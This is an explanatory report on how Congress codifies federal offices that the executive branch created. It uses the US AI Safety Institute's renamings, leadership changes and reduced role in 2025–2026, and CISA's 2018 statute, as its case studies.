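# When Congress writes executive-created agencies into law, and whether it would have protected the US AI Safety Institute

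## How federal offices are created, reshaped and abolished

Congress can create a US federal office by passing a law, and the president or the head of a department can create one by signing an order. Many offices begin with an order, and Congress codifies them later, meaning it passes a law that gives them a basis in statute. An office that exists only by order is uncodified.

Theodore Roosevelt created the Commission on Fine Arts in 1909 to advise on public buildings and monuments, and Congress gave it a permanent statutory basis the following year. This history comes from *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008), the spending-law manual of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews the executive branch for Congress. Statutes protected some advisory committees in 1993, when President Clinton told departments to end at least a third of those that no statute required.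 The total number of advisory committees fell from 1,236 to 1,088 in a year.

The same issue has come up over the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up without a statute in 2023 and remade in June 2025. Whether a law would have prevented the 2025 change is less obvious than the 1993 episode suggests, because it depends on what such laws fix and what they leave open.

The word "codify" can cause confusion because lawyers also call a provision "codified" once it has a place in the US Code, the official arrangement of federal laws by subject. A place in the Code proves little about whether an office must exist. The political scientist Jennifer Selin built a dataset of federal agencies, and its codebook, *What Makes An Agency Independent Codebook* (2018), has one variable for whether the Code refers to an agency anywhere and a separate one for whether a statute mandates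 it. The Code can also contain text that is no longer in effect. For example, the president's power to reorganize agencies expired in 1984, but its provisions remain in chapter 9 of title 5.

### Four ways to make an office

The Constitution neither establishes administrative agencies nor specifies how to create them, as two attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, which writes legal and policy analysis for Congress, note in *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (Garvey and Stiff, 2023). The Supreme Court has mostly resolved the question in Congress's favor. In a 2010 case, it described Congress as having "plenary control over the salary, duties, and even existence of executive offices". *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), also from the Congressional Research Service, centers its account on that line.

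A statute is the first and firmest route. The little case law on whether the executive branch can abolish an office that Congress established suggests that it cannot. In January 1973 President Nixon sent Congress a budget with no money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency. Congress had required the agency's grant programs to run through June 1975 and had funded them through June 1973, but the agency's head told grantees to start winding down. A federal district court in Washington stopped this. It held that a duty to carry out a program gave the official no power to discontinue it, and that the plan to terminate the office itself was unlawful unless Congress legislated otherwise. The court could rely on both a mandate and unexpired funding, and the case would have been harder without the funding.

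The second route, the reorganization plan, no longer exists. From 1932 to 1984, Congress periodically gave presidents temporary power to reorganize the executive branch. The president sent Congress a plan, and under most versions it took effect unless Congress objected, so opponents had to organize a vote to stop it. From 1949, either house could reject a plan with a simple resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) counts more than 100 plans, most of which went into effect. Many were minor, but others created the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in 1970, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978.

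In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about a different statute, that Congress cannot change people's legal rights and duties by a vote of one house. Both houses must pass a measure and present it to the president. The ruling removed the check on which the reorganization arrangement rested. Congress passed a law ratifying the old plans, in case anyone challenged the agencies created under them. In 1984 it rewrote the procedure to require a joint resolution of approval, passed by both houses and signed by the president, so a plan would fail if Congress did not act. No president used the new procedure, which expired on December 31, 1984, after about two months. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's Reorganization Authority* gives that date and notes that the act remains "on the books".

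Presidents Reagan, George W. Bush and Obama asked for the power back without success. Bills in the House and Senate in 2025 would have revived it through 2026 and widened it, so that a plan could abolish a statutory program or an entire department. A House committee approved one of them in March 2025, but neither had become law by that December.

The Carter administration wanted a Department of Natural Resources, but the reorganization law did not let a president create a department. The administration instead proposed to rename the Department of the Interior and move the Forest Service and other bodies into it. The attempt failed. In 1984 Congress, having seen that renaming a department could also change its mission, restored an old ban on renaming departments by reorganization plan.

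The third route is an executive order, which relies on powers the president already has under the Constitution or an existing statute. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority*, after 1984 the president kept only the reorganization authority that Congress has delegated by law, plus the ability to form task forces and commissions. Congress often assigns a job to "the President" rather than to a particular agency, and a general statute (3 U.S.C. 301) lets the president delegate such jobs to subordinates. The Congressional Research Service notes that these delegations are not permanently fixed. The next president can withdraw one with a signature. But a president may not move a bureau's statutory duties from one Cabinet department to another without an act of Congress, a limit that the Justice Department's own Office of Legal Counsel accepts.

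The last route, an order from a department head, is the least visible and is very common. Under 5 U.S.C. 301, the "housekeeping statute", department heads may issue regulations for the government of their department and for "the distribution and performance of its business". Other laws let them delegate functions to subordinates. Together, these powers let a secretary create an office by establishing it in writing, naming someone to run it and delegating some of the department's existing duties to it. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare set up an Office of Human Development Services this way in 1977, and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, found the move lawful. A federal appeals court later upheld a Labor Department board that no statute had created, even though the board issued final decisions in whistleblower cases on the secretary's behalf.

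The method also works on a large scale. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would combine five existing divisions and offices into a new Administration for Healthy America, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reorganization of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025). A secretary who merges offices that Congress established has to make the merger consistent with their statutes. An office that began as a secretary's order usually has no such statute, so a later secretary can delegate its responsibilities elsewhere.

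### Authorizing, appropriating and refusing to spend

Congress normally creates an office and funds it in two steps, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* traces to House and Senate rules. First, an authorizing statute establishes a body or program and sets its duties. Then a separate law, called an appropriation, provides money, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from October to September.

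Authorizing statutes often contain a clause that "authorizes appropriations" of some amount, but despite the wording, the clause provides no money. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) describes it as guidance for Congress's later funding decisions. The clause may give an exact figure or only "such sums as may be necessary", and it may cover a single year or several, typically two to five according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes in the Purposes and Frequency of Authorizations of Appropriations*.

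An office can therefore have a permanent statute but no funding. Congress also sometimes funds an office through a yearly spending law without ever passing a statute to establish it. This funding gives the office modest protection, because when Congress appropriates money to a named entity for a particular function, the executive branch generally cannot give that money to a different entity without legislation. The protection lasts as long as the appropriation does.

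Congress has also tried to stop presidents from creating bodies by withholding money. It restricted the funding of commissions in 1842, after President Tyler appointed one to investigate the New York customs house. The Attorney General wrote the next year that Congress could "paralyze a function which it is not competent to destroy" by refusing funds. In 1909 Congress barred payment for any commission, council or board unless a law had authorized its creation. Government lawyers and accountants then interpreted both laws so narrowly that they restricted very little. By 1943 a department could satisfy the 1909 law by listing a board in its budget papers, as long as Congress then passed a lump sum without objecting.

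The third attempt matters most for uncodified offices. In 1944 Senator Russell, uneasy about the agencies Franklin Roosevelt had created by executive order, won an amendment meant to make them all seek funding from Congress after a year. It is now 31 U.S.C. 1347 (*Title 31—Money and Finance*), which bars an agency more than one year old from spending otherwise available funds on its expenses "without a specific appropriation or specific authorization by law".

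The Russell Amendment's drafters expected evasion. If a new agency does substantially the same work as one that an executive order established, the law treats the new agency as having existed since the older one began, so renaming an agency does not reset the time limit. Another agency also may not spend money on the work of an agency that has lost its funding under the section.

Read literally, section 1347 would require every executive-created body to get Congress's approval by its second year. In practice it has applied more narrowly. The Justice Department decided in 1979 that it does not cover purely advisory bodies, and a 1945 law permits groups that several agencies fund together. The section still covers bodies that do more than advise. In 1982 the department's lawyers applied it to a council under the US Information Agency that was going to solicit contributions, because the council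 would be carrying out responsibilities that the law gave the agency. But a specific appropriation satisfies the section as well as an authorizing statute does, so a line in the annual budget is enough. Departments also contain many offices that no statute created, which suggests that nobody treats the section as a one-year limit on offices created by departmental order.

Weak enforcement is part of the explanation. According to Brookings' *GAO's role in appropriations oversight*, disputes over spending law seldom reach a judge because often no one has suffered an injury that entitles them to sue, and because much appropriations language leaves the details to the agency.

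The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's power to withhold money that Congress has provided. It allows two kinds of withholding, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* guide. A deferral delays spending to provide for contingencies or achieve savings. It cannot be based on a policy disagreement alone, and it must end by the close of the fiscal year. A rescission is a proposal to cancel the money permanently, for policy or any other reason. The president sends Congress a special message proposing the cut and may withhold the funds for 45 days of continuous session. If Congress does not pass a bill agreeing to the cut in that time, the agency must make the money available again. The Comptroller General can sue an agency that refuses.

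For decades, Congress rarely approved presidents' requests to cancel funding under the Impoundment Control Act. The Rescissions Act of 2025, which began with a request to cancel $9.4 billion, was the first success under this procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

The act has a gap at the end of the fiscal year. A president who sends the message in the last weeks of September can hold the money until it expires, whether or not Congress agrees. This is called a "pocket rescission". President Trump used one in 2025 to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene, giving weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. He sent another, aimed at domestic programs, on September 25, 2026. Five days of the fiscal year remained, and the House was out until after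 the November election, according to Freking (2026) in the Associated Press report *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved by Congress*.

GAO considers the maneuver illegal. It concluded in its review of the September message, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), that the act permits only temporary withholding and that the president may not withhold enacted money until it expires. States and others had already gone to court by October 2, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026). An office funded by one-year appropriations is exposed to this tactic every September, whether or not a statute establishes it.

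The act also protects money, not jobs as such. In two 2025 disputes, GAO found that cuts at the Institute of Museum and Library Services violated the act, but it found no violation in the layoffs at three oversight offices of the Department of Homeland Security.

### The seven features a statute can fix

Statutes that codify offices vary greatly in how much they specify. Suppose Congress wants to protect the Battery Safety Office, an invented office in the Department of Commerce that began as the department's Battery Testing Group. A bill could set seven features of the office in law.

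| Feature | Sample clause |
| --- | --- |
| Existence | "There is established in the Department of Commerce an office for battery safety." |
| Name | "The Battery Testing Group is redesignated as the Battery Safety Office." |
| Duties | "The Office shall test large batteries for fire risk and publish the results each year." |
| Leadership | "The Secretary shall appoint a Director, with experience in battery engineering, for a term of five years." |
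| Money | "There are authorized to be appropriated $20,000,000 for each of fiscal years 2028 through 2032." |
| Limits on reorganization | "The Secretary may not abolish, merge or transfer the Office or its functions." |
| End date | "This section shall cease to have effect on September 30, 2032." |

Whether a statute requires an agency to exist or only permits it depends almost entirely on the verb. The Food and Drug Administration's statute reads "There is established", and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's reads "There shall be". Selin codes both as mandates. The statute for the Natural Resources Conservation Service, in the Department of Agriculture, says the secretary "is authorized to establish and maintain" the service, which Selin codes as permission only.

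A bill saying that a secretary "may establish" an office gives the secretary a power, which the secretary can decline to use or stop using. "Shall establish" imposes a duty, and courts have ordered agencies to perform duties that they neglected. A "may" clause still supplies legal authority for the office's work and helps with section 1347, but it does very little to protect the office from a secretary who wants to close it.

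The name clause in the table is a redesignation, which gives an existing body a new legal name. A full redesignation also carries over the body's staff and functions. Congress uses redesignations when it codifies a body that is already operating.

Whether a statutory duty protects an office depends on who holds the duty. Statutes often assign a function to "the Secretary" without specifying an office. If the sample clause had read "The Secretary shall test large batteries", it would protect the testing but not the office, because the secretary could give the work to another bureau.

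Leadership clauses vary widely in detail. The director of the Bureau of Prisons serves directly under the Attorney General. Members of the Chemical Safety Board must have technical qualifications, and members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission serve staggered seven-year terms. Some statutes let the president remove an official only for causes such as neglect of duty, although the Constitution limits Congress's power to impose such restrictions.

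Congress sometimes makes reorganization easier rather than limiting it. The statute for the Department of Homeland Security gives the secretary power to organize the department. Secretaries used this power to move the Federal Air Marshal Service from the Transportation Security Administration to Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2003 and back in 2005.

An end date, or sunset clause, closes the body or program on a set day unless Congress renews it, so it is the only feature on the list that makes an office easier to lose.

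### A new secretary's first day

In the Battery Safety Office example, Congress has not yet acted. A previous Secretary of Commerce created the office by order, delegated some of the department's research duties to it and staffed it with 40 people, whom the department pays out of a general research appropriation. The new secretary thinks the office's fire tests are bad for business.

That morning the secretary can sign a single page that renames the office the Battery Competitiveness Office, drops the tests, gives it the job of promoting exports and puts someone else in charge. The secretary can also abolish the office the same way. Neither Congress nor anyone else outside the department has to agree. The only obstacles are laws that aren't specific to this office. The research money must still go to the purposes for which Congress appropriated it. Laying off the 40 employees, rather than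 giving them other work in the department, requires a reduction in force, the formal procedure for dismissing federal employees when an agency abolishes their positions. That procedure takes longer than a day.

If all the clauses in the table were law, the secretary could not close the office, change its legal name, merge it into another bureau or cancel the annual results. Someone with standing to sue, perhaps a manufacturer or fire department that relies on the results, could ask a court to enforce the testing duty.

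The secretary can still do a good deal to hollow out the office, meaning that it keeps its legal existence but loses most of its staff, money or work. No clause sets a number of staff, so the secretary can freeze hiring at once and transfer most of the 40 elsewhere. The wording "large batteries" allows the office to test the least controversial models first. The director has a five-year term, but the text includes no protection from removal, so whether the term alone protects the director is open to legal argument. The secretary can also ask the White House to request no money for the office in the next budget. Congress may ignore that request, but the $20 million in the statute doesn't require anyone to provide funding. The office could shrink to five people publishing a thin report every year and still comply fully with the law.

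If a statute says the secretary "may" establish the office, rather than requiring it, and sets no limits on reorganization, the secretary has nearly as much discretion as under the departmental order and could close the office immediately.

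## The AI Safety Institute and its two renamings, 2023 to 2026

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of artificial intelligence. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute the next month at Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that does measurement research and helps industry agree on technical standards. Like the hypothetical Battery Safety Office before Congress acted, the institute had no statute requiring it to exist, so a later Commerce secretary could change what an earlier one had created.

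### The institute before June 2025

Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, and by that December more than 280 organizations had joined the institute's consortium, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on how to test them. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every company building the most capable models.

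Much of the institute's early work was international. According to NIST, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model before its release, and the Commerce and State Departments hosted a meeting in San Francisco that launched an international network of similar bodies.

On January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that this ended a framework that had required companies to share safety data on advanced AI with the government. The institute stayed open because it belonged to the Commerce Department, and closing it was up to the secretary. It operated for more than four months without the presidential policy that had prompted its creation.

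Kelly left in February 2025. Other staff have left too, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. But the technical group survived, and in July 2026 the center's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the center as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

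### What Lutnick changed on June 3, 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and issued a statement with a new description of its work. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its NIST page gives that description as six tasks. The page repeats the phrases that reporters quoted in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the current list is a good guide to the original, though the two may differ in other ways.

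| Task | The institute, 2023 to early 2025 | The center, from June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines and standards | Benchmarks for assessing risk, best practices, guidance on responsible innovation | Guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Testing agreements | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; unclassified tests for national security risks |
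| Comparing US and foreign AI | No separate task | Evaluate US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of competition |
| Security flaws and foreign influence | No separate task | Look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems |
| Work with other agencies | A task force on national security testing, formed in November 2024 | Develop and run evaluations with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
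| Dealings with other countries | Joint tests with the UK; an international network of institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad; seek US dominance of international standards |

The first, second and fifth rows describe work that continued but was defined more narrowly. The center could still sign agreements with companies and test their models, but Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. "Security" replaced "safety" nearly everywhere. The Congressional Research Service sees the same shift across federal AI policy, from Biden's concern with safety, such as building human values into AI, to a later focus on protecting systems from outside threats.

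The center's tasks on foreign AI gave it a role in economic and strategic competition. Its instructions on foreign governments changed the most. The institute had brought governments together to develop common methods, and the center now also had to resist their regulation of American companies.

Lutnick's statement suggested a sharper break than the task list does. He wrote that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," but also promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called the language somewhat contradictory and described the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, instead saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name.

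The center's later output mostly supports MacKenzie on the technical work. NIST's list includes evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a paper on the statistics of AI evaluations and an agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI. The center also stayed in NIST. Even the international work partly survived. The network of institutes kept publishing testing practices, but under a name without the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

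But Carvao's point about emphasis also holds up. An office's superiors can change what it looks for while it keeps its staff, parent agency and methods. NIST says the consortium "will focus on AI innovation and adoption", with six groups working on measurement and evaluation. The evaluations from the CAISI period that NIST lists by model name are all of Chinese models, which fits the new task of assessing adversaries' systems.

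### Directors, agreements and publications in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reports that the White House forced him out, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic.

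The department gave a different account in The Daily Signal, saying it selected another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had actually started. In both, the administration could replace its choice within days without giving a formal reason.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and Quartz (2026) reported that no one gave a reason. The Commerce Department promised a new director within weeks and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the center. In early November Raman was still doing both jobs.

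The center's agreements with companies also became harder for the public to check. By the spring of 2026 it had arrangements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, which widened its coverage beyond the two companies it had agreements with in the Biden years. In May the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer in July that its testing and research were continuing.

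In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. In August, Congress began asking about the lack of publications. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

NIST's list of the center's work makes a complete halt seem unlikely. One entry, under the name CAISI, is an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. Another concerns Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, released on August 14, and a third describes a joint exercise with the British institute. The entries are undated and may have appeared some time after the center finished the work, but the center published at least one assessment after mid-June. The halt may have been temporary, or it may have applied mainly to American models, though no one in the government has said so publicly.

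The center was publishing guidance again by late November. On November 24 it released a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task, and invited comments through February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Congress, however, had asked about reports on how particular companies' models performed, and this draft was about testing methods.

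A small budget limited the center throughout. Congress provides about $10 million a year, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought the 2026 total to roughly $15 million.

### The role that Executive Order 14409 gave to others

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable AI models before their wider release. The center already did similar work, but the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never mentions the center.

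The order put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

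The three departments must consult the Secretary of Commerce, among other officials, but only "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology". The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered. The order lists officials the director must consult on that decision, but none are from Commerce.

This arrangement is defensible because the order calls for classified evaluations, which the NSA is better equipped to run, while Lutnick's statement gave the center unclassified ones. The order also left the center's existing tasks in place. But the same pattern appeared again that summer. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

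The center also had little influence on government decisions about particular models. In 2026 the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer nevertheless concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. It said this was because no one in government or at the companies was legally required to listen to the center. Bills to codify the center were under discussion by then, but none had passed.

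In June 2025 Lutnick changed the center's mission, whereas in 2026 the White House left the mission alone and gave the most important new work to other agencies.

### The second renaming

The center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because of an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It covers websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Agencies have followed it unevenly.

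The second renaming almost certainly took place between September 29 and October 12, 2026. NIST edited its topic page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30, the day after the order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name CAISSI on October 12.

The second renaming brought no visible change of mission, unlike the first. NIST's task list still contains the phrases quoted from Lutnick's 2025 statement, except that "SI" has been substituted. The new name puts innovation before standards, reversing the old order, but the list of tasks did not change to match.

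### Did the officials move to the White House?

The October 12 Reuters story was mainly about a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official told The Information that the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

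A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the center jointly. That would have been around April, the month in which Burns arrived and left.

There is evidence that the chain of command changed in practice, but no confirmation that the three officials or anyone else formally transferred. On November 8 the Associated Press, relying on two former government officials, reported that the center's officials "recently were asked to informally report to an office of the White House". The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The center itself remained in NIST, and its draft of November 24 came out as a NIST publication.

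Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worried that political officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Both effects could occur together, but neither was visible by early December. The informality also matters because a request to report to someone else leaves no order for Congress or a court to examine.

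### The changes, one by one

The events from 2025 to 2026 involved different officials and different kinds of decisions, so a statute might have stopped some of them and not others. These are the changes to test:

1. **The founding policy.** President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025.
2. **The first director and staff.** Kelly left in February 2025, and other employees left over the period.
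3. **The first renaming.** Lutnick replaced the name AI Safety Institute with Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, 2025.
4. **The emphasis.** Lutnick narrowed the work from safety to security and "demonstrable risks", and added assessments of adversaries' AI.
5. **Foreign regulation.** Lutnick gave the center the task of opposing other governments' regulation of American technology.
6. **The four-day director.** The administration dropped Burns in April 2026.
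7. **The vacancy.** The center had no permanent director from Fall's resignation in July 2026 until at least early November.
8. **The missing agreements.** The Commerce Department removed the description of three testing agreements from its website in May 2026.
9. **The reported halt to publication.** The administration stopped the release of model assessments in June 2026, though apparently not completely or not for good.
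10. **The bypass.** Executive Order 14409 gave the main roles in a new testing system to other agencies in June 2026.
11. **The second renaming.** The center became CAISSI between September 29 and October 12, 2026.
12. **The reporting line.** By November 2026 the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to the White House.

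## The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian federal networks and helps companies and state governments protect infrastructure such as power grids. Congress created CISA by statute in November 2018. The department had created CISA's predecessor, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, in 2007, but even that included offices that Congress had told the department to keep. People often simplify this history by describing CISA as an agency that the executive branch created and Congress later codified.

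CISA is a useful comparison for the AI Safety Institute because it has a technical mission and a long, detailed statute, and because the White House it has answered to since January 2025 resents some of its past work.

### Section 872 and the directorate of 2007

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 combined offices from many departments into one department, and section 872 gave the new secretary unusual freedom to rearrange them. The U.S. Code's *Reorganization* section lets the secretary move functions between officers and "establish, consolidate, alter, or discontinue organizational units". The secretary can do this through a reorganization plan from the president, or alone, by giving the relevant committees of Congress reasons and 60 days' notice, without needing their approval.

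Section 872 lets the secretary close an uncodified office after 60 days' notice, but only Congress can abolish a unit, program or function that a statute establishes or requires the department to maintain.

Michael Chertoff, the second secretary of homeland security, began a review of the department's structure as one of his first actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Reorganization*. The department records in its own history that the July 2005 reorganization abolished three directorates created by the 2002 act and transferred their responsibilities elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the limit in section 872. Transferring the responsibilities doesn't obviously resolve the conflict, because the limit covers units as well as functions.

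After Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed a law in 2006 that moved much of the Preparedness Directorate, which the 2005 changes had created, into the Federal Emergency Management Agency, but did not restore the old structure. The directorate kept a few offices, including those for infrastructure protection and cybersecurity, and the under secretary who ran them. The department renamed it the National Protection and Programs Directorate, as the secretary explained to a House committee in *Implementation of the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006* (2007).

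The department then used section 872 to expand the directorate. It notified Congress on January 18, 2007, and the changes took effect 72 days later, on March 31. The department set up an Office of Risk Management and Analysis, enlarged and renamed an office that dealt with state and local governments, and brought in US-VISIT, a program that used biometric data to identify foreign visitors.

These additions were easy to undo. By 2016 the department had moved the risk office and the state and local office out of the directorate and had renamed US-VISIT. The Office of Infrastructure Protection, which Congress had specified in 2006, was still there. This fits the division that section 872 draws, though a few offices prove little.

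### Why the department needed Congress

By 2016 the directorate had outgrown its original role as a headquarters office. Its staff had risen from a few hundred to more than 3,000, plus about 13,000 contract guards who protected federal buildings. In a 2016 report to Congress, *Cyber and Infrastructure Protection Transition Way Ahead*, Department of Homeland Security officials complained that the directorate's headquarters worked like a holding company. Each part of the directorate ran its own administration, and cybersecurity and physical security staff confused companies and cities by approaching them separately.

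The department wanted to merge this work and rename the directorate Cyber and Infrastructure Protection. It also wanted to make it an "operational component", a body that carries out work in the field rather than supporting headquarters. The department considered leaving the structure alone and improving its procedures, but thought that would be slow. It also considered creating an agency for cybersecurity only. Officials rejected that because an attack on a computer network can cause physical damage, and because two agencies would need two sets of support staff.

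The department expected the plan to change little for roughly 80 percent of positions. About 650 people would have moved to a part of the organization with a different mission.

The department told Congress that the plan "will require legislation", both to reallocate functions and to establish the new name, even though section 872 seems to give the secretary the power needed. One reason was that statutes already set out some of the leadership positions. The other, given in a footnote, was that each year's spending law barred the department from using its money to reorganize under section 872.

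So the secretary still had the power in permanent law but could not spend anything to use it. Congress has kept this restriction. The department's 2026 spending law (Congressional Record, 2026) provides no money for section 872 unless Congress explicitly authorizes it later, except to wind down an office that deals with weapons of mass destruction. The ban has to be renewed each year, but while it lasts it is stricter than section 872 itself because it also covers units that no statute requires.

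Congress did not enact the 2016 plan. Representative Michael McCaul introduced the next bill in 2017. MeriTalk reported that it moved fairly quickly through the House but ran into delays in the Senate. The House passed it on December 11, 2017. The Senate passed an amended version on October 3, 2018, so the House had to vote again on November 13. President Trump signed it three days later as Public Law 115-278, more than two and a half years after the department's report.

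The new name mattered to the people who worked there. The day after the Senate vote, Christopher Krebs, who ran the directorate and became CISA's first director, said the name "clarifies and signifies our mission," according to GovernmentCIO Media's *Homeland Security Restructures to Face Evolving Cybersecurity Landscape*. The department could not make this change without Congress, whereas the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute seven years later with an announcement.

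### What the 2018 act fixed

CISA's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (2018), a notice the agency issued that month, says the law "establishes" CISA. The main clause of the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, however, redesignates the old directorate, which "shall" be known as CISA. The act does use "There is established" for two divisions inside the agency, cybersecurity and infrastructure security.

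| Feature | What the 2018 act provides |
| --- | --- |
| Existence | Makes the old directorate into CISA and requires it to have three divisions |
| Name | Sets the name and applies it to every earlier federal reference to the directorate |
| Duties | Gives the director 11 responsibilities and the secretary 17, most of them broad |
| Leadership | Requires a director who reports to the secretary, a deputy, and a head for each division; sets no terms of office and no protection from removal |
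| Money | Authorizes no additional funds |
| Limits on reorganization | Requires 60 days' notice before the secretary moves certain functions between divisions |
| End date | None |

The act strongly protects the agency's existence and name. Because a statute now requires the agency, a secretary cannot abolish it under section 872 and would have to ask Congress to change its legal name.

The statute is weaker on duties, although it imposes many. The director "shall" lead cybersecurity programs, coordinate a national effort against risks to infrastructure, and provide technical help to infrastructure owners who request it. None of these clauses sets an amount of work. The agency would be carrying out the last duty whether it helped ten power companies a year or a thousand. The secretary must also give the agency "a staff of analysts having appropriate expertise", but the statute doesn't set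 a number.

The act also does not mention elections or the National Risk Management Center, the agency's hub for analyzing threats that cut across industries, though both later became important to the agency. An official could cut the election work or the center without contradicting a specific clause, although some of the work might still fall under a general duty.

The limit on reorganization is narrow too. At least 60 days before moving functions between the two main divisions, the secretary must certify to Congress that the move is necessary, brief the committees and tell the public. This rule covers only the functions that the act lists for the heads of those divisions, not layoffs, hiring freezes or the rest of the agency.

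Under section 5, the act gives the secretary no new powers, and section 6 requires the department to carry out the act with money it already had. The act also made the organization smaller by moving the biometrics office to another part of the department and requiring the secretary to find a new place for the service that guards federal buildings. These limits probably made the bill easier to pass, but the act provides no funding target for anyone to cite when a president proposes cuts.

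### A third of the staff

Conservatives had criticized how CISA handled election interference and misinformation, and the second Trump administration came into office believing that the agency had helped suppress conservative views, as Temple-Raston and Smalley reported in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (2025). In April 2025, a person with direct knowledge of the plans told them that the agency wanted to cut about 1,300 employees and contractors.

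Those plans called for significant cuts to the National Risk Management Center in particular. Some of its work might move to the Cybersecurity Division, one source said. That would have moved work from a unit that the 2018 act does not mention to one that it establishes. The 60-day rule would probably not have applied, because it does not cover the center's work.

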